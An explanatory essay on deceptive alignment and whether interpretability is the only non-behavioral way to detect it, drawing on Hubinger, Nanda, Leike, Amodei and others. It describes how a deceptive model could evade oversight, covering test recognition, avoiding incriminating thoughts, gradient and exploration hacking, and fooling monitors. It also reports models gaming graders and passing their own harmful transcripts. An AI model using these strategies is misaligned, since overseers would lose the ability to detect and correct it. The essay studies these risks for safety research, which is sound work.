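# Is interpretability the only non-behavioral defense against deceptive alignment?

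## What deceptive alignment is and what could count as evidence against it

Deceptive alignment is a hypothesized failure in which a model has aims that its developers did not intend and behaves well because it expects good behavior to serve those aims. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the term. Developers mostly judge a model by its behavior, and a deceptively aligned model would behave as they hope for as long as they could correct it. They could therefore learn very little from its good record about what it would do afterwards.

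A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, turns inputs into outputs using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, developers run the network on many tasks and score its outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the score. Because the score depends on the outputs, two networks with different goals can earn the same one. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a lamp that always lights ten seconds after a button is pressed and never otherwise. A system whose goal is to press the button and a system whose goal is to light the lamp will both press as often as they can. Neither is hiding its goal. To be deceptively aligned, a system must also understand that it is in training and choose its behavior accordingly.

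The same paper illustrates the incentive with an agent on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but the agent wants to reach corner B in as many episodes (separate runs of the task) as possible. Training can change the agent only after each of the first two of five episodes, and going to B in either one turns it into an agent that wants A. If it goes to B immediately, it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it can reach B in the remaining three. An agent that wants B and knows these rules therefore goes to A during training. An agent that wants A does the same, so someone who watched only the first two episodes couldn't tell them apart.

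For the incentive to exist, the agent's objective has to extend beyond the current episode and across changes to its weights. Otherwise it has no reason to care what training does to it. It also has to know that training is selecting it for something, and roughly for what, or it will see no reason to give anything up now. Finally, it has to expect the threat of modification to end, because it gains nothing by playing along if supervision lasts forever. A model that wrongly expects the threat to end may behave just as deceptively. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives a similar list for what it calls scheming: awareness of the training situation, goals beyond the episode, and a belief that scoring well now will bring the model, or other AIs, more power later. None of this shows that the conditions are likely to all hold at once in a real system, and Hubinger and colleagues treat possibility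 and likelihood as separate questions.

More training may not fix deceptive alignment. While a model's own objective interferes with the task, training has something to correct. Once the model cooperates completely, its objective hardly affects its outputs, so training puts little pressure on that objective to change. Hubinger and colleagues describe the objective as "crystallizing". A deceptive model may also keep behaving well after training ends. Redwood Research's *There are two fundamentally different constraints on schemers* says that a model may behave well to avoid being altered by training or to avoid giving its developers evidence against it. The second motive would still apply after the model's weights stop changing, because its developers can take it out of service.

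### Error, flattery and lying on instruction

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) reserves "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Much of what people call AI deception doesn't fit this definition. A model that gives the wrong date for a battle or invents a reference has made an error. Flattery is a closer case, because a model that praises a bad business plan can do real harm. But developers can measure flattery in the model's answers and train the model to do it less, whereas a model engaged in strategic deception might work against the measurement. When a prompt asks a model to play a swindler, the model may make false statements only to follow the prompt, and Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether such cases count.

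One scale for classifying deception comes from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its body and cannot stop doing so. An opossum that plays dead responds to a threat, but by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe, and would act differently with a different opponent. A model that researchers have fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples) to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice is probably most like the opossum. Testing this would require changing what the target is likely to believe and checking whether the model's behavior changes with it.

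Deceptive alignment is narrower than strategic deception in that it requires hidden aims, which a program that bluffs at poker because its makers want it to win does not have. But it doesn't require false statements. A deceptively aligned model could write correct code and give accurate answers for months, misleading people only about why it did so.

It can also be hard to say which aims are the model's own. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, counts the highest-level goals that stay stable across contexts and excludes a goal that a single prompt supplies. A model might have no such coherent goal, only preferences that particular situations activate. Apollo Research would then call it deceptively aligned with respect to a preference if it robustly deceives to satisfy that preference.

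### Oversight, generalization and validation

In July 2023, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a research team and a plan that explicitly dealt with deceptive models. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a four-year goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. The team would first build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use it to do most of the remaining work. Under this plan, the team urgently needed to know whether it could trust the automated researcher.

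To train models on work too difficult for people to judge, the plan relied on scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, explained the reasoning to Filan in the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He said that judging work is usually easier than producing it, so a model that writes critiques can point out bugs a person would have missed. He also described a way to check the critic. Researchers train one copy of a model to tell sound answers from subtly damaged ones and ask another copy to critique the answers. If the first copy recognizes flaws that the second leaves out, the critic is probably not reporting everything the model can detect.

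For tasks that nobody could supervise even with help, the plan turned to generalization, where training on one set of tasks carries over to others. The team's best-known result comes from OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), which used a GPT-2-level model to supervise the far stronger GPT-4. GPT-4 then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, including on problems where the weak supervisor had failed.

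Oversight and generalization both improve what a model learns to do under supervision, but a deceptively aligned model would already be trying to do well under supervision. Leike therefore wanted separate validation methods to distinguish a model that is trying to help from one that is pretending to. He stressed that developers should not train on these methods, so that passing would be an independent signal. The announcement named two of them, a search for problematic behavior and a search for problematic internals. A footnote lists assumptions that could break down, including the assumption that models can't detect and undermine supervision during training. If that assumption fails, the search for problematic behavior may fail too, so some researchers conclude that only the search of the internals is left. But Leike called interpretability, the study of what a network does through its weights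 and activations, "neither necessary, nor sufficient", and saw a good chance of solving alignment by behavioral means alone.

Finally, the team would test the whole arrangement by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether its methods caught them. Leike proposed harmless goals, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase or running a Python command that does nothing. The researchers would note how much help a model needed before it could lie consistently and still pass. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, before it could complete this program, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members, as Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous...*. The division of labor persisted, however, and in late 2025 Smith and colleagues still found researchers frequently arguing that only interpretability can help with strategic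 deception.

### Four kinds of evidence

Someone who wants to know whether a model is deceptively aligned can examine its outputs, its written reasoning, its weights and activations, or the process that trained it.

Outputs are answers and actions: the code a model writes, the files it deletes, its replies under questioning. They are plainly behavioral evidence.

Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes a particular input. They change with every word, while the weights stay fixed after training. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer below. Developers can record all of these numbers exactly and change them to see what happens, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent. Leike pointed out to Filan that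 single neurons help represent many concepts, and that each concept is spread over many neurons.

For that reason, researchers often look for directions instead of neurons. If a layer produces 4,000 activations, we can treat them as the coordinates of a point in a 4,000-dimensional space. A direction in this space is a list of 4,000 multipliers. To measure how far an input lies along it, we multiply each activation by its multiplier and add the results. With three activations (2, −1, 0.5) and the direction (0.5, 1, 2), the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labeled examples which direction best separates, say, lies from honest statements. Its output counts as non-behavioral evidence because it is computed from activations, although people usually label the examples based on what the model said or did.

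The training process is another source of non-behavioral evidence. Developers know what they rewarded, and can ask whether training would have encouraged goals that extend beyond a training episode or taught the model much about its own situation. The network's architecture also provides evidence, since it limits where reasoning can take place.

Written reasoning is harder to classify as either behavior or a view inside the model. Many current models produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before they answer or act. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give two good reasons for treating it as a view inside. First, when training scores only the final answer, it shapes the reasoning indirectly, as it does activations, so the text may contain things that training punishes in an answer, such as an intention to cheat. Second, transformers,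 the design behind nearly all leading language models, have to write out sufficiently long reasoning. While the model processes one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a result from a late layer can return to an early layer only through a written token.

Even so, the model writes its chain of thought with largely the same weights that produce its answers. Korbak and colleagues describe how pressure on the answers can spill over into the reasoning, and how developers sometimes reward the reasoning directly for being short or keeping to a style. A model that learns of a monitor might write with the monitor in mind, and it might do its incriminating reasoning in activations while the text looks harmless. A model with a motive to look good could in principle make its reasoning look good by the same means as its answers. For deceptive alignment, chain of thought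 therefore belongs on the behavioral side, however useful it is for catching misbehavior now. In the OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues call monitoring of this text effective but possibly fragile. Usage varies, however. The Redwood Research essay *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* mentions inspection of the chain of thought separately from behavioral evidence.

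### Measuring whether a detector works

Most detectors produce a score, and researchers commonly summarize the scores with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores above a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A deployed detector also needs a threshold at which it raises an alarm. Suppose researchers have 100 deceptive transcripts and 1,000 honest ones, and they set the threshold so that 10 of the honest ones trigger the alarm. The false-positive rate is then 1 percent. If 60 of the deceptive transcripts also trigger it, the detector has 60 percent recall at that false-positive rate. The false-positive rate has to be low because deception may be rare. If 100 out of 100,000 transcripts were deceptive, this detector would raise 60 true alarms and 999 false ones.

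A high AUROC does not guarantee useful recall. If 20 of the 1,000 honest transcripts score above every deceptive one and the other 980 score below every deceptive one, the AUROC is 0.98. But any threshold that allows only 10 false alarms lies above all the deceptive transcripts' scores, so recall at a 1 percent false positive rate is zero.

Recall also determines how reassuring a clean result is. Redwood Research describes the case for a model's safety as a starting estimate based on the training process, plus an update from tests before release. Suppose the starting estimate is a 10 percent chance that a model is misaligned, and an investigation wrongly flags 1 percent of aligned models. If it catches 80 percent of misaligned models, a clean result lowers the chance of misalignment to about 2 percent. If it catches 20 percent, the chance only falls to about 8 percent.

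To measure recall, researchers need cases that they know to be deceptive, and Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks examples it can label with confidence. The usual substitute is a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so that they can test methods for finding it. Leike's stress test was a proposal to build such models. One well-known group of them misbehaves only when a certain phrase appears in the input, and Smith and colleagues ask whether these models deceive strategically or have merely acquired a reflex. If it is only a reflex, a detector that works on these models might still miss strategic deception.

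Evaluation awareness, in which a model represents or says outright that it is being tested, complicates the tests further. Korbak and colleagues note that this sometimes happens and can change how models behave. An honest model may also say that a scenario looks artificial, so evaluation awareness does not prove deceptive alignment. But it is part of the knowledge a model would need for a deceptive strategy, and a developer who finds it has less reason to assume that good behavior will continue outside the test.

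## The case that only interpretability can catch a deceptive model

If good behavior can't separate a deceptive model from an aligned one, developers need some other kind of evidence, and many of them look for it inside the network. In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), Evan Hubinger gets most of the way to that conclusion by elimination. Hubinger was the lead author of the 2019 paper that introduced deceptive alignment, and he now works at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. In its strongest form the argument has four premises:

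1. A deceptively aligned model acts as an aligned model would wherever it thinks someone may be watching.
2. Behavior therefore cannot separate the two. Oversight rewards both alike, generalization extrapolates from identical data, and behavioral tests return identical results.
3. The two models nevertheless compute differently.
4. Interpretability methods can read that difference, and the model does not control it as it controls its answers.

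If all four are true, and no other non-behavioral evidence can reveal the deception, only interpretability can catch the model. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that looking for deceit by talking to a model is a bit like looking for terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them.

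### Two policies that pass the same tests

A policy is a rule that gives a response to every input. Suppose policy A always helps, and policy D responds exactly as A does, except that it sabotages the work when the input contains the factors of RSA-2048. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes, and nobody has published its factors. Anyone could check a proposed pair by multiplying, but no tester can supply the factors needed to trigger the sabotage. Hubinger credits the example to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher.

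| Input | Where it occurs | Policy A | Policy D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to fix a bug | Training | Fixes it | Fixes it |
| Question about its goals | Test | Says it wants to help | Says it wants to help |
| Staged chance to copy its own weights | Test | Declines | Declines |
| Request to fix a bug, plus the factors of RSA-2048 | Deployment | Fixes it | Plants a flaw |

Let O be the set of inputs that developers can produce, and let d be the deployment input in the last row. For every x in O, A(x) = D(x). Training adds up a score r(x, response) over inputs in O, so both policies get the same total. Scalable oversight improves r, but the totals remain equal. Any method that predicts the response to d from the responses on O has the same data for both policies, so it makes the same prediction for both and is wrong about one of them. A test suite also uses only responses to inputs in O,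 so it gives both policies the same result. Because each test result is as likely under A as under D, a developer who initially assigns a 10 percent probability to D should still assign it 10 percent after a million tests.

Premise 2 thus follows from premise 1, provided the match on O is exact. The prime factors stand for any sign of deployment that is easier to recognize than to fake. Hubinger argues that because such signs exist, a model can outdo its testers by assuming it is in a test until it sees very compelling evidence that it isn't.

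But a model this cautious would miss most of its opportunities to misbehave. If it waits for proof that it isn't being tested, which it will rarely get, it will do good work for nearly all of its deployment. If it settles for more common signs, developers can record the situations where those signs appear and replay them as tests. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger recommends a similar approach: evaluating models on real high-stakes usage, such as the work they do for researchers inside AI companies. He expects this to help only temporarily. Past usage differs systematically from future usage, so he thinks models will probably learn to recognize these tests too.

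### How close current models come to the first premise

Some evidence suggests that models already behave differently when they believe they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (FAR.AI, 2025) reports findings that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research presented. Evaluation awareness rose from 1–2 percent in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 percent in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns reward. Covert harmful behavior increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it.

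These models were still far from policy D. They reasoned in writing about what the grader wanted and searched for files with names like "grader.py", which is how researchers noticed. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* says that in the known cases of misalignment, models also put the misaligned reasoning in their chain of thought, and researchers could bring out the behavior with invented scenarios. Leike told Filan that lying consistently isn't easy. A model that lies only sometimes and admits it when asked poses little threat.

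So premise 1 describes a more disciplined model than any researchers have caught. This is only weak evidence that no such model exists, since researchers would not have caught a model that satisfied premise 1. It may also apply less to future models. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Leike says the field is still doing alignment "on easy mode" because its models aren't really superhuman yet, and Hubinger agrees.

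Some people who do not conclude that interpretability is the answer also support the negative half of the argument. One obvious response to policy D is to search hard, before release, for inputs on which the model does something terrible. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* describes this as a useful part of a plan, but argues that a search that finds nothing is unlikely to give strong evidence that a model isn't scheming.

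### Tests that change the model

The proof with A and D treats each policy as fixed, but developers can also retrain a model and observe how it then behaves. Two models with identical responses might react differently to the same training. *When can we trust model evaluations?* addresses this possibility by distinguishing capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it tried, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it would try.

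Retraining works rather well for revealing hidden capabilities. If developers suspect that a model is hiding what it knows about biological weapons, they can collect questions with known answers, split them at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. If the model is underperforming on purpose, training should correct this. To prevent that, the model would have to manipulate how training changes it, which researchers call gradient hacking. It might, for example, commit itself to failing badly whenever it notices its goal has changed, so that training steers away from changing the goal. Hubinger thinks this would be very difficult without special help, such as a database where the model can record its commitments.

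Reinforcement learning is easier to resist, because it can only reward what the model tries. A model that knows how to train other models on rented servers could deliberately fail at it every time during the evaluation. Training would then have no success to reward, and the developers would conclude that the model lacks the skill. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Developers can first train the model on human demonstrations to produce some successes, but only for tasks that people know how to do.

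Neither kind of retraining reveals what a model would do by default. If developers train a model to answer questions about weapons and it does, they learn only that it can. Hubinger considers a cleverer use of retraining, in which developers show a model examples of deception from other models, then reward it for finding deception in its own network. A deceptive model could notice that the developers have no example of its own kind of deception and choose not to report it, so training would never have a successful report to reinforce.

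On this account, two ways to evaluate alignment remain. One is to observe the model without retraining it, which requires the model not to game the test. The other is to evaluate how well its developers understand it. Hubinger lists the key assumption that would make each kind of evaluation trustworthy, but for the one based on understanding he writes "???". His argument by elimination therefore leaves evaluating understanding as a candidate without showing that it works.

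The elimination may also be incomplete. Premise 1 concerns what a model does when it *thinks* someone may be watching, so an experimenter can get around it by changing what the model thinks. The experiments Hobbhahn described did roughly this by altering evaluation awareness and then observing behavior. A sufficiently careful model might resist such manipulation, but the two toy policies cannot show how well the manipulation works.

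### From a difference to a readable difference

Premise 3 is nearly a matter of logic. Apart from random choices between words, a network's output depends only on its architecture, its weights and its input. If two networks with the same architecture respond differently to d, their weights must differ.

The difference can be very small, however, and may not appear in the activations on any input that developers can try. Suppose an early layer in both networks computes s, which is 1 when the input contains the factors of RSA-2048 and 0 otherwise. A later unit outputs the larger of 0 and w·s − 1, and any positive output triggers sabotage. The networks differ only in the weight w, which is 0 in network A and 2 in network D. On every input in O, s is 0, so w·s − 1 is −1 and the unit outputs 0 in both networks. A developer who recorded every activation across the whole test suite would therefore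 get identical records for the two networks. On d, s is 1, so the unit outputs 1 in network D and 0 in network A.

The developer could find the difference by comparing weights, but in practice there is no aligned twin to compare with. Even if there were, a difference in weights wouldn't mean much, because two aligned networks that started training from different random weights would also differ almost everywhere. To use premise 3, a developer has to recognize which of a single network's many features indicate deception, and the argument doesn't guarantee that anyone can.

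Network D deceives by reflex, and a model that deceives strategically may contain more internal evidence than one telltale weight. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), FAR.AI's deception team argues that strategic deception takes more internal work. White-box tools use a model's internals, while black-box tools use only its inputs and outputs. The team grants that a model could learn to answer "No" automatically when someone asks whether it is misaligned. But a model that deceives only when it won't get caught, or that invents plausible excuses for suspicious behavior, has to stay consistent across many situations. To do that, it probably needs a strong, consistent representation of the truth it is hiding and of the fact that it is deceiving. This is a hypothesis about how networks accomplish a task, so it has to be tested by experiment.

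The team also built three models to show where black-box monitoring fails. One served as a safety monitor and judged nearly all transcripts accurately, but it passed its own transcripts when they contained help with biological weapons, even though nobody had labeled them as its own. Another wrote code that worked only for the single test case it had seen, then persuaded a much weaker monitor to accept it, even though the researchers had warned the monitor about this trick. The third always used the word "incidentally" in answers about physics and denied having a goal to do so unless the user gave a password.

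The first two make a good case for a monitor that has no aims and cannot follow an argument, such as a simple probe. The third is less convincing as an example of a secret that outputs cannot reveal. The model denies its goal but acts on it in every physics answer, so someone who read enough of those answers might notice. A deceptively aligned model in the sense of premise 1 would not act on its goal during tests.

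Researchers can already record every activation, so the obstacle is knowing which ones to look for. Leike gave Filan a rough estimate of how much data the search might take. If a single neuron indicated whether code was flawed, the number of labeled examples needed to find it would grow only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Each example would rule out about half of the remaining candidates, so around 20 would be enough for a million neurons. Leike added that networks don't really work this way. The estimate also assumes correct labels. These are easy to get for flawed code, because researchers can plant the flaws, but they aren't easy to get for deceptive alignment.

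FAR.AI's team acknowledges related problems. The simplest probes can find only what a network represents along a single direction. They may also detect the wrong representation, one that accompanies deception only in the training examples. The team thinks this could be a bigger problem for white-box methods than for black-box monitors, which are usually language models with broad knowledge of the world.

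Interpretability also has limited coverage of a model's concepts. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. A feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons that corresponds to a recognizable concept. He believes even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3 percent of them.

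Understanding part of a model may be enough to catch deception by luck, but it can't show that the model isn't deceptive. Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) distinguishes best-case transparency, understanding some chosen part of a model, from worst-case transparency, establishing whether a property exists anywhere in it. Ruling out deception requires worst-case transparency. Even if researchers understood most of the parts, he writes, deception could be in the rest or in how the understood parts interact.

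### Whether the model controls its own internals

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the last clause of premise 4. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* defends that clause by comparing oversight of a model's behavior with oversight of its thinking. Overseeing behavior gets harder as models become more capable, because a more capable model is better at pretending to be aligned. Hubinger sees no similar fundamental reason for overseeing a model's thinking to get harder, since a more capable model is "not clearly" better at pretending without thinking about the pretense.

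Three years earlier, he had given reasons for doubt in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*. He suspects that a deceptive model would have many simple ways to evade inspection, even without knowing how its weights and activations encode its thoughts. It could adopt a policy of rarely thinking about deception, or commit to acting aligned until something very strange happens and only then reconsider. He compares this to people who learn to beat a lie detector by reasoning about how it works. During an inspection, such a model might have no deceptive thoughts to find.

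The two essays are compatible, because "not clearly" allows for both. But the later argument does not rule out a possibility raised in the earlier essay, that a model could avoid certain thoughts and so exercise some control over its internals without any special access to them. How much this matters probably depends on how often deception requires active thought, which may differ between a model that has to improvise lies every day and one that only has to wait.

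Chris Olah co-founded Anthropic and began one of the first systematic efforts to work out what the parts of neural networks do. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger reports Olah's idea that interpretability gives developers a "mulligan", or second try. They can inspect a model before deployment, discard it if it has learned something dangerous, and train another. Hubinger adds that this could help a lot, but with the same reservation that the model must not be trying to deceive the tools, which excludes the case premise 4 is about.

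Developers can also spoil interpretability evidence by using it to guide training. Amodei recommends treating interpretability like a test set, the examples developers keep out of training so that they can evaluate a model fairly. Training directly on interpretability results would destroy their independence. Consulting them too often during one training run would do the same more slowly, because each change developers make in response passes a little information about the test into training. If developers keep adjusting a run until the tools find nothing, they may have removed the problem or only made it harder to detect.

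### The best route and the only route

For the four premises to show that only interpretability can catch a deceptive model, every other kind of non-behavioral evidence must fail, including evidence from the training process and the architecture. The premises do not address either one. Policies A and D tie on every score, but that does not make them equally likely, and how a model was trained might be evidence for one of them.

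Hubinger recognized this in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023). He proposed requiring developers to show that they understand what sort of model they got and why, with stricter requirements for more capable models. He would accept justifications other than interpretability for expecting a training process to produce a safe model, and said explicitly that he was not asking for an interpretability-based standard. He also suggested that preventing deception may be easier than detecting it in a finished model, which may by then be a capable adversary. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* describes a middle way, in which developers use interpretability to check for something that deception requires, such as long-range planning, before any deception arises.

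The same 2022 essay comes closest to claiming that only interpretability can catch a deceptive model. Hubinger wrote that he could feel good about humanity's chances only in worlds with powerful transparency tools, and he called transparency "the least replaceable necessary condition". By November 2025, interpretability was one of nine directions on his list. He suspected that the strongest evidence about whether a training setup causes misalignment would have to come from testing the setup on model organisms beforehand.

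The others make weaker claims. Leike did not consider interpretability necessary and named generalization as another possible check. Developers could supervise a model on easy problems and use what they know about how it generalizes to cross-check its work on hard ones. FAR.AI's team calls white-box methods "a more promising path" and wants to combine them with black-box monitoring. Amodei says in a footnote that he doesn't mean to imply that interpretability is the only tool for reducing risk. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who once believed the stronger claim, wrote a critique of it with Amodei's essay in mind. He later corrected the post because Amodei does not explicitly make that claim.

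Amodei wants interpretability to work like an MRI scan that would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, along with many other problems, and he thinks it is the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that AI is dangerous. In April 2025 he said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic's stated goal was earlier and more modest, that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei chose that date with some urgency because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

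In an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic reported that interpretability methods had become an important part of how it assesses alignment. That is progress in putting the methods to use, but it doesn't show how many problems they miss. Even if Anthropic meets the 2027 goal, a tool that detects most model problems could still fail on deceptive alignment, because most problems don't involve a model trying to avoid detection.

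## The case that interpretability is one imperfect layer among several

In May 2025 Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, published a critique, written in a personal capacity, of the claim that only interpretability can defend against deceptive alignment. He still wants researchers to work on interpretability. But he doubts that it, or any other current line of research, will let people evaluate or monitor a superintelligent system with high reliability, by which he means something like a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe.

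Nanda accepts that faking internals seems much harder than faking answers, but he complains that people then make an "isolated demand for rigor", holding behavioral tests to a strict standard that they don't apply to interpretability. They reject a behavioral test because a capable deceiver might pass it, but they should also ask how often an interpretability tool would miss the same deceiver, since a tool that is hard to fool can still be inaccurate.

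### Why the tools may never be reliable enough

Most of Nanda's reasons would apply even if models never tried to hide anything. The first is that interpretability tools miss things, partly because many concepts overlap in the same neurons, a problem called superposition that Leike described to Filan. One way to separate the concepts is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The approximation is never exact, so some information is always missing, and researchers can also misread the features they do find.

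It is hard to tell how much any of this matters, because researchers can't directly check their explanations against what a network is doing and have to rely on indirect measures of varying quality. Nanda also expects models to contain a "long tail" of special cases and partly learned patterns alongside their cleaner structure. He guesses that deception, like other important capabilities, is in the cleaner part, but he can't be sure.

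Like Hubinger, Nanda thinks proving a negative is especially hard. It isn't clear whether researchers would have to understand 90 percent of a model or 99.99 percent to rule out deception. He is therefore more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it isn't.

Most of the best interpretability results come from toy models or older language models. Extending them to the newest models will probably require a lot of work by other AI systems, which also make mistakes. A capable model might also learn to organize its computations so that particular tools cannot read them.

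Some of these reasons are likely to last longer than others. Better tools could reduce the errors, and Nanda thinks scaling is tractable. But a search that finds nothing will remain hard to interpret until researchers know what their tools miss. Nanda isn't very confident in his forecast, partly because he can't predict what large numbers of automated researchers might discover. They might, for example, be able to inspect every feature in a dictionary in detail.

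### Errors that do not coincide

An unreliable detector can still improve a set of safeguards if it catches cases that the others miss. Suppose a probe catches 60 of 100 deceptive transcripts and a monitor that reads the chain of thought catches 70. If their errors are independent and developers investigate an alarm from either one, they miss 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 percent of the transcripts and catch 88. But if the probe misses every transcript that the monitor misses, developers catch only the 70 that the monitor would have caught alone.

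The order of the layers also matters. Nanda suggests using probes as a cheap first layer that triggers a more expensive test, such as a language model that monitors the chain of thought, when a probe detects something. If the monitor sees only the transcripts that the probe flags, and their errors are independent, this arrangement would catch 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 percent. It would save money and reduce false alarms, but it could never catch more than the probe's 60 percent. To catch more than that, developers would have to make the probe more sensitive or send the monitor some transcripts that the probe did not flag.

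Deceptive alignment makes it harder to assume that layers of defense fail independently. A model that recognizes tests could pass many behavioral tests for the same reason, so running more of them might help very little. A probe could still work if it read something the model had not learned to suppress. But if the model avoided thinking about its aims during tests, the probe might fail too.

Nanda also wants to use interpretability to improve behavioral tests. Researchers could use it to suppress evaluation awareness during a test. If a model puts a vulnerability into important code, interpretability might suggest an explanation that researchers could check by other means. He thinks behavioral methods have room to improve too. Developers could edit a model's chain of thought so that the model seems to have concluded it isn't being tested, or question many copies separately and look for inconsistencies.

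Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, describes the hope as detecting 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time, with other techniques covering the rest. That would fall far short of 99.9 percent reliability, but it could help with AI systems that are dangerous without being superintelligent. Nanda thinks helping with those systems is enough to justify the work.

### A model that is 99.9 percent understood

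One commenter on Nanda's post thought that researchers might not have to prove that a model has no circuit for deception (a circuit is a group of parts that together produce some behavior). If they understood 99.9 percent of the model, they could run only that part, which would leave out any deception circuit in the other 0.1 percent. The reduced model might be good enough to automate research, or to act as a trusted overseer while researchers worked on the rest.

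The proposal is attractive because nobody has to find the deception. In the earlier example with the factors of RSA-2048, the aligned network and the deceptive one differ in a single weight, which doesn't affect the output on any input developers can try. Researchers would not need that weight to explain the deceptive network's observed behavior. If they ran only what they had explained, they would remove the sabotage without knowing about it.

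One respondent accepted the principle but said that nobody was close. The respondent knew of no explanation that accounted for more than roughly 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny parts of a model it covered. In an opening statement in the earlier dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant similarly complained that current work fails to explain much of models' performance.

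Another reply concerned what counts as "understood". A sparse autoencoder can rebuild a model's activations from labeled features, but those features' exact values may contain information that the labels don't describe. Suppose researchers label a feature "text about cooking", and its value is 3.2 for one recipe and 3.7 for another. If they remove the unlabeled part but copy these values into the reduced model, later layers can still use the difference, perhaps to detect whether the recipe came from a test.

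A stricter definition would require the explanation to be sufficient by itself. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Leo Gao, 2025) describes a way to check this. Researchers write an explanation of when a feature activates, use it to simulate the feature's activations, and substitute these for the real ones. If the model performs as well as before, the explanation has captured the information the rest of the network uses. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, says that the strongest measures researchers can devise give every existing technique a score of exactly zero, so any higher percentage depends on a more lenient measure.

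The second reply suggested that a stricter definition might rescue the proposal, but still raised doubts. Even if every part made sense separately, thousands of small heuristics might combine into something nobody had foreseen. The reply also put the chance that a superintelligence could hide something in a supposedly understood system above 0.1 percent. Its main concern, though, was whether researchers could reach that level of understanding at all. If they could, it considered the commenter's plan plausibly helpful.

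### Whether training polishes outputs more than internals

Another commenter worried that experiments were making behavioral methods look too good. Researchers can get models with hidden goals to reveal them by asking direct questions or by writing the first few words of the answer, but the models they study usually haven't had much training to make their outputs look harmless. Companies put far more work into making their products seem like friendly chatbots, and those products may learn to say nice things much more thoroughly. Internals might therefore be more faithful than outputs in real products, even if the reverse is true in laboratory experiments.

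This is a good reason to check results from model organisms before applying them elsewhere, although the commenter offered it only as a possibility. Training on outputs also shapes a model's internals, though only indirectly.

Nanda agreed in principle, but said he had tried to list behavioral methods that could work despite such training. Another reply pointed out that research on AI control, which tries to keep AI systems safe even if they are misaligned, usually assumes that these methods fail. Control research relies mostly on evidence that a model cannot do something harmful, and polished answers affect that evidence much less.

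### How two laboratories changed their programs

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. They write that even near-complete reverse-engineering still seems "far out of reach", and that the field's useful results have come from very incomplete understanding. They now choose a safety problem, find a task on current models that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first.

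The researchers' experience with sparse autoencoders was part of the reason. They spent much of 2024 on the method and improved its scores on measures such as how accurately it rebuilt activations, but couldn't say what a given level of error meant in practice. They learned more from testing it on specific tasks. For example, they had predicted that probes built from sparse autoencoder features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They still consider sparse autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but prefer other methods when they know what they want to find.

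Their main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic, whose existing alignment tests showed the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly falling to 0 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. A team led by Jack Lindsey found a direction in the activations associated with evaluation awareness and subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behavior then appeared about 8 percent of the time. The researchers found the problem by changing the model's internals and measured it by watching behavior, so they needed both methods. They removed only part of the model's awareness, so 8 percent isn't necessarily its rate outside tests.

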